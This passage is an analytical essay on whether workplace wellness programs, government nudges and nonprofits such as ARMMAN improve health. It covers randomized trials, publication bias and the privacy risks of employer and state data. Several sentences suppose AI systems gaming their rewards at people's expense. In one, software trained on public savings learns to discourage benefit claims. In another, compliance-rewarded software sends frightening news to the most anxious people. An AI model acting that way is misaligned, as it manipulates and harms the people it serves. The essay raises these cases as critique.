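In July 2016, researchers invited 12,459 employees of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign to join a study, and 4,834 enrolled. The researchers randomly gave 3,300 of them access to a two-year program called iThrive and kept the other 1,534 as a control group (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019, *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*). Each year began with a health screening and a questionnaire, which produced a scorecard of things to improve. Participants could then take classes on subjects from weight management to tai chi, with paid time off to attend. The researchers also randomized the rewards, which ranged from $50 to $650 over the two years for someone who completed everything.

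In the first year, 56 percent of employees with access completed the screening and questionnaire, and 27 percent completed an activity in the fall. Most employers get lower participation, so low turnout doesn't easily explain the later results.

Of the 42 outcomes the team examined after a year, 40 showed no significant effect, including every measure of medical spending, productivity and health behavior. People with access to the program were about four percentage points more likely to say they had ever had a health screening, and about six points more likely to say that management made health and safety a priority. The second effect faded the next year. Spending, sick leave and gym visits still showed no significant change after 30 months.

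Clinicians also measured participants' weight, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar. *Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health, Health Beliefs* (Reif, Chan and colleagues, 2020) found no significant effect on these measures, diagnoses or use of medical care after two years. Among workers with access to the program, 92 percent had a primary care doctor, compared with 86 percent of those without access. Only 1,761 people came to the final screening, which makes the clinical measurements less reliable than the insurance records.

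Small trials can miss real effects, so Jones and colleagues compared their results with 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programs affect medical spending and absence. Their 95 percent confidence intervals excluded 84 percent of those estimates. A widely cited 2010 review had found that each dollar spent on wellness programs saved $3.27 in medical costs and $2.73 in absence costs. At the most favorable end of a 99 percent confidence interval, iThrive would have saved $2.61 in medical costs and $0.60 in absence costs per dollar spent.

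Smaller savings remain possible. The first year cost about $152 for each person with access, and the 95 percent interval includes medical savings of up to about $250. The program could have paid for itself, although the best estimate was that spending rose slightly.

### Why the participants looked like a success

The university could have advertised a much better result by comparing the people who took part with those who didn't. Jones and colleagues made that comparison among workers with access to iThrive to see how misleading it would be. The table shows first-year differences, adjusted for workers' earlier characteristics.

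| Outcome | Participants vs. non-participants | Randomized comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | $104 less a month | $52 more a month |
| Campus gym visits | 2.2 more a year | 0.8 more a year |
| Ran in a local race | 2.4 points more likely | 1.1 points less likely |
| Left the university | 6.3 points less likely | 2.3 points less likely |

None of the differences between the randomly assigned groups is statistically significant. The differences between participants and non-participants are all significant except the one in spending, which is close to the savings found in earlier studies.

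The randomized comparison covers everyone who had access, so the researchers scale up the difference to estimate the effect on participants. For example, if half the people with access join and the whole group's average bill falls by $10, the saving per participant is about $20. The 99 percent confidence interval for the study's estimate of the effect on participants excludes a saving of $104 a month.

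Participants had lower medical bills because they already differed from the employees who didn't join. In the 13 months before the study, they had spent $115 less a month. They had also visited the gym more and were more likely to have run in a local race. Adjusting for age, pay, earlier spending and dozens of survey answers only reduced the first-year gap from $137 a month to $104. In an article for Scientific American, the researchers asked how anyone could adjust for "intrinsic motivation or grit." Vitality's savings study has the same problem, and it matched members on far fewer characteristics.

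### Saving money without improving anyone's health

Because of this gap, an employer can also profit from a wellness program whose classes achieve nothing. If offering the program attracts more of the kind of worker who joins one, the firm's medical costs fall.

Jones and colleagues calculated how much participants' share of the workforce would have to rise for the program to pay for itself. About 22 percent of eligible employees would take part at a cost of $271 each, or about $59 per eligible employee. During the program's first year, participants' medical bills were $1,658 a year lower than non-participants', so replacing a non-participant with a participant would save $1,658 − $271 = $1,387. Since $59 is about 4.3 percent of $1,387, participants' share would have to rise by 4.3 percentage points. Using the gap from before the program, $1,384, it would have to rise by about 5.3 points.

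Another employer, a public program or the workers themselves would still have to pay the sicker workers' bills. The same is true of the sicker people an insurer avoids by advertising in running magazines.

The trial found no sign that iThrive kept more people at the university. About a fifth of employees had left after 30 months, the rate was almost the same in both groups, and the confidence interval excludes an improvement in retention of 2.4 percentage points or more. The program might still have attracted healthier applicants, but the trial couldn't test this because everyone in it already worked at the university. The trial shows that employers have a motive to use wellness programs to sort workers by health, but not that they use them this way.

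An employer might not want all of the workers who joined, either. Participants had taken slightly more sick leave before the program than non-participants, and fewer of them worked over 50 hours a week. They were less likely to come from the lowest-paid quarter of the staff. People with very high medical bills and people with none both tended not to join.

### The trial at BJ's Wholesale Club

University employees may be unusual, but a trial among much lower-paid workers at BJ's Wholesale Club had similar results. According to J-PAL's *Workplace Wellness Programs to Improve Employee Health Behaviors in the United States*, about 84 percent of the company's employees earned hourly wages. Average annual pay was around $25,000 for full-time workers and $10,000 for part-time workers.

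In *Impact of Workplace Wellness on Health, Health Care, and Employment Outcomes* (2019), Zirui Song of Harvard and Katherine Baicker of the University of Chicago randomized whole worksites instead of individuals, which let them test a program that used group activities and tried to change workplace culture. They had written the favorable 2010 review with the economist David Cutler, so they were not hostile to wellness programs.

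*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (2019) reports 18-month results for 32,974 employees at 160 worksites. Dietitians at 20 of the sites ran eight courses on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. Employees at those sites were 8.3 percentage points more likely to say they exercised regularly and 13.6 points more likely to say they were managing their weight. The program had no significant effect on 10 clinical measures, 38 measures of health care spending and use, or workers' absence, performance and time in the job.

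The researchers then extended the trial to three years, offering 12 courses at 25 sites and using 135 other sites for comparison. HealthPayerIntelligence's *Wellness Programs May Not Significantly Impact Healthcare Spending* reports differences of 5.9 points for exercise and 6.9 points for weight management, among more than 48,000 employees in total. Clinical measures, spending and job outcomes still did not change significantly.

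Workers reported both improvements themselves, and those who had just taken a nutrition course may have given the answers they knew sounded good. Baicker was more hopeful in KFF Health News' *Workplace Wellness Programs Barely Move The Needle, Study Finds*, saying that habits have to change before health can. Three years may be too short to prevent much diabetes or heart disease. But US workers stay with an employer for a median of only 4.2 years, by the researchers' figure, so many employers would lose them before the savings arrived.

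Only about 28 percent of employees at the program sites completed at least one course, so a benefit limited to them could be hard to detect in an average across all employees there. The trial is strong evidence against the idea that the program saved BJ's a lot of money, but weaker evidence that the courses helped nobody.

Song and Baicker thought the program might still be worthwhile as a perk. MedCity News' *In another blow to workplace wellness programs, study finds no improvement* (2021) reports their view that workers seemed to value it, though the evidence on saving money or improving chronic conditions was "underwhelming." An employer could reasonably offer a program as a perk, and would then have less reason to pressure anyone to join.

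### Would a better program have worked?

Defenders of wellness programs say these two were too general or too weak. A commentary published with the first BJ's results suggested focusing on workers at higher risk. Jim Pshock, who founded the vendor Bravo Wellness, told KFF Health News that rewards below $400 "generally incentivize things people were going to do anyway."

Bigger rewards can bring in more people. *The Impact of Financial Incentives on Health and Healthcare* (Einav, Lee and Levin, 2017) examines a large US employer that tied substantial payments directly to workers' health. About 80 percent of eligible workers took part, and their health improved over four years. At Illinois, where the maximum reward for one year was $350, larger rewards also increased participation, but each additional dollar had less effect.

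Some evidence also supports targeting programs at workers who are ill or at higher risk. In a 2014 report on PepsiCo cited by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, RAND concluded that helping workers manage chronic diseases could lower costs significantly, while encouraging healthier lifestyles might not. In *The Financial Impact of an Employee Wellness Program*, Boyce, DeVoe and colleagues (2024) estimated the savings from a University of Rochester program to reduce heart disease. In earlier work, nearly half of the program's participants at moderate or high risk had done better than predicted.

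None of these three studies randomized workers, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway, especially among people chosen for a bad reading.

Some recent research has the same problem. *Improvements in body composition, functional capacity, and cardiovascular fitness* reports that health care workers in the United Arab Emirates lost weight and became fitter during a 90-day program, but the study had no control group, and the paper calls for randomized trials. *Sustainable Workplaces and Employee Well-Being*, a 2025 review of exercise programs at work, found benefits across very different studies. In one study, health care staff who got a paid hour a week for exercise became more active and reported better mental health.

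The newer randomized evidence comes mostly from outside the workplace. The 2025 diabetes trial tested the sort of focused, year-long program that defenders recommend, but it had no untreated group and didn't measure an employer's savings. Google's 2026 PEARL trial included an untreated group but found only a small gain in walking. A targeted program may well improve some workers' health, but no randomized trial has yet shown that it would save their employer money.

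### What changes when the boss is the operator

Running a targeted program also requires knowing who is sick. SHRM advises employers to leave outreach about chronic conditions to insurers or outside companies, because workers' health information is confidential.

The Illinois study suggests how much an employer could learn about its workers. For each participant, the researchers linked salary, promotions, sick leave, medical claims and swipes of an ID card at the gym. They also added race results by matching published names, ages and hometowns. They had participants' informed consent and the approval of three ethics boards. A manager with the same data could use it to decide whom to promote, and the worker might never find out.

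Averages protect workers' privacy less than they seem to. Business Group on Health's *2026 Employer Well-being Strategy Survey* (2026) reports that employers now use dashboards to follow health trends and inform leaders. An average for 5,000 workers reveals little about any of them, but if a team of six shows a jump in mental health claims just after one member returns from leave, coworkers can guess whose claims they were.

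Employers often use money to pressure workers to take part. KFF's *2023 Employer Health Benefits Survey* found that 67 percent of large firms offering biometric screening, such as blood pressure and cholesterol tests, used incentives or penalties to get workers to complete it. Some workers have gone to court over whether such programs are voluntary.

Rewarding some workers can also penalize the others. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, and 560 of them earn a $500 discount on their health insurance by completing a program. To recover the $280,000 cost of the discounts, the firm raises every worker's yearly contribution by $280. The participants gain $220 each, the other 440 workers pay $280 more each, and the firm pays nothing for the rewards. If participation follows the Illinois pattern, a larger share of the 440 than of the participants will be low-paid or seriously ill.

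Firms don't have to finance rewards this way, but KFF's *2026 Employer Health Benefits Survey* (2026) found that 44 percent of large firms had already responded to projected cost increases by raising workers' share of the premium.

Workers can feel pressure to join a wellness program even when no money is at stake. If a supervisor organizes a walking contest, people may join because they don't want to look lazy or unfriendly. Someone with an illness that nobody at work knows about has to choose between struggling through the contest and inventing an excuse.

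Employers also want output, which can conflict with rest. A warehouse worker who sleeps badly might benefit most from a different shift. An AI coach run by her employer could suggest a breathing exercise or an earlier bedtime, but is unlikely to suggest refusing overtime. This advice might all be sound and still not address the cause of her bad sleep. But an employer, unlike an app company, can change her schedule or pay for an hour of exercise.

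### What AI personalization could fix

AI could remove some of the obstacles in the earlier programs. At Illinois, employees had to book a screening and complete a questionnaire before they could take a class. An app can start with a short conversation whenever a shift worker is free. In the diabetes trial, people were more likely to start the app than the program with human coaches.

Higher participation wouldn't be enough, because the Illinois trial found no significant benefit for participants either, even though they had received some personal advice in the scorecard. An AI coach might work better because it could follow up every day and adapt to what a worker does, but PEARL's small effects give little reason to expect large savings.

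*AI revolution needed before a crisis in employee health* (Benoit, 2026), a Newsweek opinion article, proposes that employers use AI to detect possible health problems earlier, if they put privacy, consent and professional oversight ahead of profits. Detection alone may not achieve much. iThrive increased screening but had no significant effect on diagnoses of diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. But nearly nine in ten of its workers had already been screened, so earlier detection might help more where fewer people see a doctor.

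Personalizing wellness programs would probably help employers sort workers by medical cost more reliably than it would improve workers' health. Predicting who will join a program is easier than changing someone's habits, and at Illinois the people who joined were cheaper to insure. The more data an employer's software has on who responds to health messages, the better it can estimate who will have low medical bills.

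Even an employer with no interest in sorting could end up favoring healthy workers. Suppose the software can invite only one of two workers to a screening. The first is a runner who would have an 80 percent chance of attending uninvited and an 82 percent chance if invited. The second has untreated diabetes and works two jobs, and an invitation would raise her chance from 5 to 15 percent. Software rewarded for the number of invited people who attend will choose the runner. It would choose the second worker if it were rewarded for the difference an invitation makes, but the employer would have to leave some workers uninvited at random to measure that difference. Inviting her instead of the runner would also lower the employer's reported success rate from 82 percent to 15.

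An employer might also pay more for health care at first, because a worker who discovers she has diabetes needs treatment. Companies that sell AI coaching to employers, as Vitality now does, could show that they reach such workers by reporting results for all eligible workers rather than only the most engaged.

### How employers do on the five tests

An employer's authority comes mainly from the employment contract. The employer can require a forklift driver to take safety training, because the driver's mistakes could injure people at work. That authority doesn't cover what the driver eats at home. Workers could give the employer more authority through a union agreement, but a manager's belief that everyone would be happier if they lost weight is not enough.

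The Illinois program handled consent well. People chose to enter the study, and those given access to the program could skip every activity. Outside funders paid for the rewards, and the university had no influence over the design beyond its own regulations. In an ordinary workplace, the person asking for consent may also decide who gets a raise, so a worker's agreement is weaker evidence of what they want.

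To pass the openness test, an employer would have to tell workers what it hopes to save, what the software maximizes and exactly what managers can see. Business Group on Health says employers could do more to make vendors use AI transparently, but workers need the explanation as much as the benefits department does. They also need a way to contest a wrong reading or a harmful goal without discussing their health with a supervisor. An outside clinic could handle these complaints if it were allowed to change the advice and restore lost rewards.

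The penalty for leaving a wellness program depends on a worker's pay as well as the size of the reward. Most rewards are modest. Jones and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which an estimated 13 percent of large firms offered more than $500 a year. But $500 is about 0.8 percent of the average salary in the Illinois study, 2 percent of a full-time BJ's worker's pay and 5 percent of a part-time worker's. A professor could turn it down to keep her medical history private, but a part-time cashier who did the same would give up more than two weeks' wages.

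## Are governments better placed to steer public behavior?

A government that insures everyone for life keeps the money it saves by preventing disease, while an insurer loses those savings when its members leave. A cashier who changes jobs leaves her employer's wellness program and often her insurer, but she usually stays under the same government. If she develops diabetes at 60, taxpayers will probably pay for much of her treatment, wherever she worked at 35.

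Governments can also claim a mandate. A legislature can make reducing diabetes an official goal, and voters can remove the people who chose it. And governments have tools that other operators lack, such as taxing cigarettes, building sidewalks and banning smoking in public places. The National Academies' *Behavioral Economics* (2023) credits a campaign with many parts for a 58 percent decline in US smoking between 1964 and the early 2000s.

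Some people who want governments to do more would still prefer that another institution run the software. In *Behavioral Economics Megastudies are Necessary to Make America Healthy*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Stebbins and Perakslis (2025) propose that the U.S. government fund a private platform to simultaneously test dozens of ways to encourage healthy habits. They call the government's own large health studies slow and bureaucratic, and they doubt that health insurers have a real incentive to encourage healthy lifestyles.

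### What government nudges achieve

More than 200 public bodies around the world, often called nudge units, now apply behavioral science to policy. Two of the largest in the United States gave researchers the results of every trial they had run, including the failures. One is the Office of Evaluation Sciences, which works with federal agencies. The other, which works mostly with cities, is the North American branch of the Behavioural Insights Team, which began inside the British government.

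*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 126 of these trials with nudge trials from academic journals. Typical nudges included a letter encouraging service members to re-enroll in a savings plan and a postcard asking residents to fix up their homes. The comparison excluded financial rewards and changes to default options. The table combines the results with details from DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper.

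| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people sent each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Took the action without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average gain from a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The two economists attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, which small trials made worse. Suppose a reminder really raises vaccination by 2 percentage points, and 20 teams each test it on a few hundred people. Chance will push some results up to 7 or 8 points and others below zero. If journals print only the impressive results, readers will conclude that the reminder adds 7 or 8 points. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences in the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person, for example, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails.

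A gain of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile when an agency has to send the letter anyway. That figure may also understate what the units can do, because an agency that tests several versions can keep the best one. But *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2022) found that US city departments used the tested nudge in later communications after only 27 percent of 73 trials. Some of the other nudges had presumably failed, but a city that ignores a good result loses the benefit of testing.

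Even the 1.4 points may be a little high, because a complete list of trials doesn't stop staff from choosing which outcomes to emphasize within each trial. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found statistical signs that reports from the two units left out some results in which nudges backfired. They call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. They also checked 32 of the federal office's published analysis plans against its final reports. Thirty reports gave the planned main outcome or disclosed a change, but 28 of the 32 plans didn't specify a sample size, which leaves staff free to stop collecting data once the result looks good.

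### The dispute over publication bias

The academic evidence has caused a bigger argument. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If it were 3,000 steps a day, an effect of 0.43 would mean 1,290 extra steps.)

*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the same data by combining several statistical models of how journals might filter out disappointing results, giving the most weight to the models that fit best. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, or 120 steps in the same example. For health nudges, it fell from 0.31 to 0.01. Effects varied in nearly every area, so some nudges might work even if the average one doesn't.

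Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that the correction goes too far. About 91 percent of the published effects are positive. The models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a curve centered near zero implies that almost as many nudges were harmful as helpful, and that researchers never published the harmful results. But the same published results could arise if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired. The data alone can't distinguish these explanations. A different method, which uses only the positive results, estimates their average at 0.37, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60.

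The two sides are partly answering different questions. An official with an untested idea can't know whether it will work, so the average effect of all nudges, including the failures, is the safer guide. An official who has run a good trial can use its result instead. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, gives a broader average, drawn from 6,327 randomized trials of nudges, incentives and skills training. The average effect was 0.173 before correction for publication bias and 0.063 after it. The corrected effect is small, but the researchers are confident that it is above zero.

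### Vaccination reminders

Reminders to get vaccinated are among the better-tested public nudges, and the largest effects in recent big trials come from letters sent through a government's own mail system. In *Electronic Nudge Letters to Increase Influenza Vaccination Uptake*, Lassen, Johansen and colleagues (2024) studied 299,881 Danes aged 18 to 64 whose chronic illnesses entitled them to a free flu shot. The researchers identified them through national health registries and randomly assigned them to receive no letter or one of six versions. The letters came through Digital Post, the official mailbox that Danes get automatically at 15. A named hospital doctor signed each letter, which included a link for booking an appointment.

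*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of text messages about Covid boosters on 3.66 million US customers of the pharmacy chain CVS. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* reports a similar test of 14 messages.

| Message | Vaccinated without it | Gain |
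|---|---|---|
| Danish letters, people with diabetes | 36.5% | 9.1 points |
| Danish letters, people with other chronic illnesses | 25.9% | 12.3 points |
| CVS texts | About 5% | 1.05 points |
| The 14 booster texts | 12.4% | 0.7 to 1.9 points for all but one |

The Danish result doesn't prove that people obey governments more readily than pharmacies. The Danish researchers counted every flu shot over about 14 weeks, while the CVS team counted only boosters given at CVS within 30 days. Many people may also have first learned from the letters that they qualified for a free shot. The gap is smaller in relative terms. The CVS texts raised vaccination by 21 percent, and the Danish letters raised it by 25 percent among people with diabetes. To measure the effect of the sender, researchers would have to send the same letter from a ministry and from a company.

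Sending a message mattered more than how it was worded. The eight CVS messages added between 0.95 and 1.20 points, so choosing the best over the worst gained only a quarter of a point. Software that matched messages to individuals might gain more, but a government can get most of the benefit of a simple reminder without any AI.

One of the eight messages offered a free Lyft ride to the pharmacy and back. Behavioral scientists and members of the public both predicted it would do better than the other reminders, but it didn't. The White House had run a similar program with Uber and Lyft from May to July 2021, and according to Milkman and colleagues, nobody evaluated whether it worked.

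Habits are harder to change than whether someone gets a flu shot, which takes a few minutes once a year. The National Academies describes a trial in which patients given free heart drugs after a heart attack still took them only 45 percent of the time, about six points more than patients who paid the usual charges.

### Does nudging distract from bigger changes?

Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent much of their careers on nudges and now think the field went in the wrong direction. Their 2023 paper, *The i-frame and the s-frame*, distinguishes policies that help individuals cope with a system (the "i-frame"), such as a calorie-counting app, from policies that change the system's rules (the "s-frame"), such as a sugar tax. It argues that nudges have small effects and also draw attention and support away from taxes and regulation.

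Their most direct evidence comes from Loewenstein's experiments with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. People who learned of a possible nudge toward green energy became less supportive of a carbon tax, apparently because they hoped the nudge would be a cheaper solution. When the researchers told people how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax rose. In a Japanese field study, households that had to report their own energy-saving actions also became less supportive of a carbon tax.

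Chater and Loewenstein add that companies facing regulation have long promoted the idea that social problems come from individual weakness. Research methods can favor nudges too. An agency can easily send two versions of a letter to randomly chosen taxpayers, but can rarely give half of them a different tax system, so officials who insist on randomized trials will find more evidence for letters than for tax reform.

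People who work in nudge units reply that they never meant to replace taxes and laws. Some say they used behavioral science to show British officials that exercise advice alone would do little about obesity, because the food around people strongly influences what they eat. They also find the distinction between changing individuals and changing systems blurry, since individuals and systems shape each other. The evidence that nudges distract from taxes and laws is limited. It mostly concerns energy and climate, and a review that Chater and Loewenstein themselves cite found that environmentally friendly behavior reduced support for policy only slightly. Smoking fell while governments combined warnings, taxes and bans.

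AI probably makes the distraction more tempting. A minister who proposes a sugar tax has to fight the food industry and may lose votes, while one who launches an AI health coach gets a modern product, industry support and rising step counts to report. Personalized messages also sound more powerful than a standard letter, although they had only a small effect in Google's PEARL trial. The experiments on carbon taxes suggest that governments can reduce the temptation by publishing the coach's measured effect alongside an estimate of what a tax or a new park would achieve.

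A government could also use an AI coach to find out which systems need changing. Some of PEARL's users complained that messages assumed they had sidewalks nearby. Google can respond by sending those people different messages, but a city can build the sidewalks. If 5,000 residents of one district tell a public coach that they have nowhere safe to walk, making the district safer to walk in would be a better response than rewording the reminders.

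### When a government's interests differ from the public's

Elections encourage governments to favor short-term results. A program that prevents heart attacks in fifteen years costs money now, but a later minister gets the credit, so the current one may prefer to measure success by app downloads. A treasury also has a conflict of interest, because it saves money not only when people avoid hospital, but also when they give up on a benefit they are entitled to or die before collecting much of a pension. An AI system rewarded for public savings could learn to discourage people from claiming benefits.

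A British government effort to steer people on benefits caused a small scandal in 2013, when the Guardian reported that jobseekers had been taking an online test of their "strengths" that could give the same results whatever they answered. The test was introduced with the Behavioural Insights Team, and people risked losing benefits if they refused to take it. Officials defended it as a way to build confidence, but it relied on people believing that the test was real.

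Police and immigration authorities can also obtain data gathered for health. Singapore's government told residents that it would use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace Covid contacts. In January 2021, it admitted that police could obtain the data for criminal investigations, and a law passed the next month limited this to serious crimes. In the United States, the Associated Press reported in June 2025 that health officials had given immigration authorities personal data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. An AI coach would hold more intimate records, such as when someone sleeps, where they walk and how much they say they drink.

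Hungary offers a clear case of a government using personal data for party advantage. Human Rights Watch found that before the 2022 election, the government sent messages supporting the ruling party's campaign to people who had given their contact details when registering for Covid vaccines. A government with a learning system could favor its own party less visibly. It could send more helpful reminders to districts it hoped to win, or time good news about a program for the week before a vote, without mentioning politics in any message.

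Even a government that shares the public's goal can use methods many people would reject. In March 2020, behavioral scientists advising the British government wrote a paper listing ways to get more people to follow social distancing rules. They said that "hard-hitting emotional messaging" should be used to make complacent people feel more personally threatened, and that messages should also make clear how people could reduce the danger. Later advertisements showed seriously ill patients and asked viewers to look them in the eyes.

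Critics, including some psychologists, accused the government of deliberately frightening the public without its consent. Simon Ruda, a co-founder of the Behavioural Insights Team, wrote in 2022 that the level of fear had been the worst mistake of the pandemic response. Some of the scientific advisers objected that their paper had set out options, and that their broader advice had favored supporting people over scaring them. An honest warning about a dangerous virus was bound to frighten people, but in messages from December 2020 that the Telegraph later published, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, talked of using a new variant to "frighten the pants off everyone." That plan fails the publicity principle because no minister would have announced it publicly.

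Letting software learn how people respond to fear would be particularly dangerous. A system rewarded when people comply could identify those most likely to do so when frightened and send the worst news only to them, including people already too anxious to leave the house.

### Canada's Carrot Rewards

Canada tried splitting the work between governments and a company. Carrot Rewards, an app from the Toronto company Carrot Insights, launched in British Columbia in 2016 with federal and provincial funding, and other provinces joined later. Users earned points for answering short health quizzes and reaching personal step goals. The points went to loyalty programs they already belonged to, and they could spend them on things like movies, groceries and flights.

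Marc Mitchell and colleagues studied the first 12 weeks of the walking program, when reaching a day's goal earned points worth 4 Canadian cents and nobody could earn more than about $5. Among 32,229 users in British Columbia and Newfoundland and Labrador, the average in the twelfth week was about 116 steps a day higher than at the start. Keen users gained much more, but a selection effect could explain that.

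Carrot's evaluation had no control group, so the app's true effect could be zero or more than 116 steps. Some of the increase might have happened anyway, since PEARL's control group walked more at first without any messages. But Carrot's evaluation also ran from summer into fall, when the weather may have reduced walking. Mitchell had been a paid consultant to the company behind the app and held stock options in it.

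The app had more than a million users by June 2019, when the company ran out of money and shut it down. Governments had paid to attract those users but hadn't committed enough to keep the service going, and the company hadn't found another source of income in time. Optimity, a wellness company whose customers included insurers, later bought the app and relaunched it.

The governments that paid for Carrot had a lifelong stake in their citizens' health, but their contracts lasted only a few years. The case also shows that it matters who holds each of an operator's powers. If a government pays a company to build an audience for healthy habits, the company's next owner may serve different customers. The government could prevent this by owning the app and its data itself, as Singapore's Health Promotion Board does with Healthy 365, or by specifying in the contract what happens to the data if the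 company fails.

### Government programs in 2026

Singapore's NudgeRank is still the clearest example of a government operating a behavior-change system at scale. Other governments have mostly chosen to pay for such services or promise them. In December 2025, the US agency that runs Medicare announced ACCESS, a ten-year program due to start in July 2026. It pays healthcare providers for using technology to help patients manage conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and full payment depends on patients' results.

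Paying providers for lowering patients' blood pressure is much better than paying them for getting patients to open messages. But a provider can raise its success rate by recruiting patients who were likely to improve anyway. Medicare could detect this by choosing at random which eligible patients to invite.

In its ten-year health plan, published in July 2025, the British government promised to add an AI companion to the NHS App, which patients in England already use to book appointments and order prescriptions. It also promised new schemes to reward healthy behavior. The health service should ask patients for consent again if the companion moves from answering their questions to trying to change their habits.

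### How governments do on the five tests

Governments have the strongest claim to authorization, provided a law names the goal. A law on preventing diabetes can justify messages about diet, but a health ministry's general duty to promote well-being shouldn't let it steer people's friendships or their views on immigration. A legal mandate doesn't guarantee trust. In surveys, people rated nudges from policy makers lower than the same nudges from independent experts.

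Governments do less well on consent. The Danish researchers used medical records to select who would get a letter, and an ethics committee decided that they didn't need participants' consent because the trial left people free to choose. That seems reasonable for one letter about a free vaccine, but it would be much less reasonable for a system that studied each person's reactions for years. People who dislike such a system also can't switch to another government. Singapore does better in one respect, because residents decide whether to install Healthy 365.

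Openness varies even between nudge units. The Office of Evaluation Sciences publishes its analysis plans, but Maier and colleagues tried several times to obtain the Behavioural Insights Team's plans and couldn't. They recommend publishing plans and full results, and paying outsiders to check for mismatches between the two. If a government ran a learning system, publishing how its messages differed between districts would also make it harder for the government to favor the ruling party's voters.

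People can ignore most public nudges, such as letters, without penalty, but not when the sender also controls their benefits, visa or parole. A jobseeker may not believe that an AI coach from the benefits office is optional, even if it is. Keeping the coach in a separate agency, with a legal ban on sharing its data, would make the assurance that it is optional more credible.

People can contest a government's decisions through courts, ombudsmen, freedom of information requests and elections, which is more than any company offers. But these routes are slow, and elections are poorly suited to objecting to a single measure such as a phone notification. These routes also work worst for groups with few votes. A majority may be happy with a system that pesters people who are overweight, so those people need a right to complain that doesn't depend on winning an election.

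## Can nonprofits run these systems without the same conflicts?

A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay and no election to win, which might make it a safer operator than an insurer, an employer or a government. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known reason for trusting nonprofits in a 1980 law review article. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a more recent article, calls his theory the leading economic explanation of why nonprofits exist.

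When buyers can't judge the quality of a service, a contract doesn't protect them, because they don't know when the seller has broken it. Hansmann called this problem "contract failure." *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the examples of nursing care and famine relief abroad. A donor in Ohio can't see whether the food arrived, so a company could ship less and pay the difference to its owners. A nonprofit can pay its staff reasonable salaries but can't legally distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so its managers have less to gain from cheating.

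Behavior-change systems seem to fit this description well. People see the messages they get but not the reward the software maximizes, and a nonprofit has no owners who would profit from a reward that favored screen time or cheaper care.

But the rule restricts what a nonprofit does with its surplus, not what its software maximizes. A manager who can't collect dividends may still want a bigger budget, and could choose a reward that produces the numbers donors like. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) points out that patients can't easily judge dentists either, yet most dental practices are for-profit.

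*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure applies to donors and not to customers. The people who receive a charity's messages are rarely the ones who pay for them, so they usually can't withhold money when they are dissatisfied, as a donor can.

### How ARMMAN decides whom to call

The strongest deployed example is in India, where the charity ARMMAN works to reduce death and illness among mothers and young children. Its mMitra program sends women free recorded voice messages from pregnancy until a year after the birth. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line and roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers phone women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening, but *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World*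 (2023) reports that they can call only about 2 to 4 percent of the women each week.

Researchers at Google worked with ARMMAN on SAHELI, software that chose which women to call. ARMMAN began using it in April 2022, and the project served more than 350,000 mothers before it ended in summer 2025.

Each week, the software counts a woman as engaged if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. The reward is 1 for each engaged woman and 0 for everyone else, so the system uses listening as a proxy for health, much as NudgeRank used opened messages.

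The software then estimates how likely each woman is to be engaged the following week, with a call and without one. Most women have never had a call, so their own records can't show how they would respond. The original version sorted past participants into 40 clusters with similar listening habits and pooled the data within each. It assigned new participants to a cluster using factors such as age, education, income and who in the family owned the phone.

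The table gives invented figures for three women who have stopped listening.

| Woman | Chance of listening next week without a call | Chance with a call | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Bina | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Chitra | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

Mathematicians call this kind of problem a restless multi-armed bandit. Each woman is like a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit," and health workers can call only a few women a week. The bandits are "restless" because women start and stop listening even when nobody calls them.

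The software ranks the women by a score called the Whittle index. A woman's index is the bonus ARMMAN would have to earn for not calling her to make calling and not calling equally good. If only the next week mattered, the index would be 0.40 for Asha, 0.10 for Bina and 0.03 for Chitra. The real index also includes later weeks, so it is higher for a woman who would probably keep listening once she started again. Health workers call the women with the highest scores.

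This directs calls to the women whose listening they would increase most, but Chitra may never get one. Perhaps her husband takes the family's only phone to work, and she needs more help than a call can provide. Tambe and Taneja write in *Making every call count*, an article on Google's blog, that the software finds the women most at risk of disengaging. But the index ranks women by how much a call would help, and *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* describes reaching those at high risk of dropping out as an open problem for ARMMAN.

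### What the ARMMAN trials found

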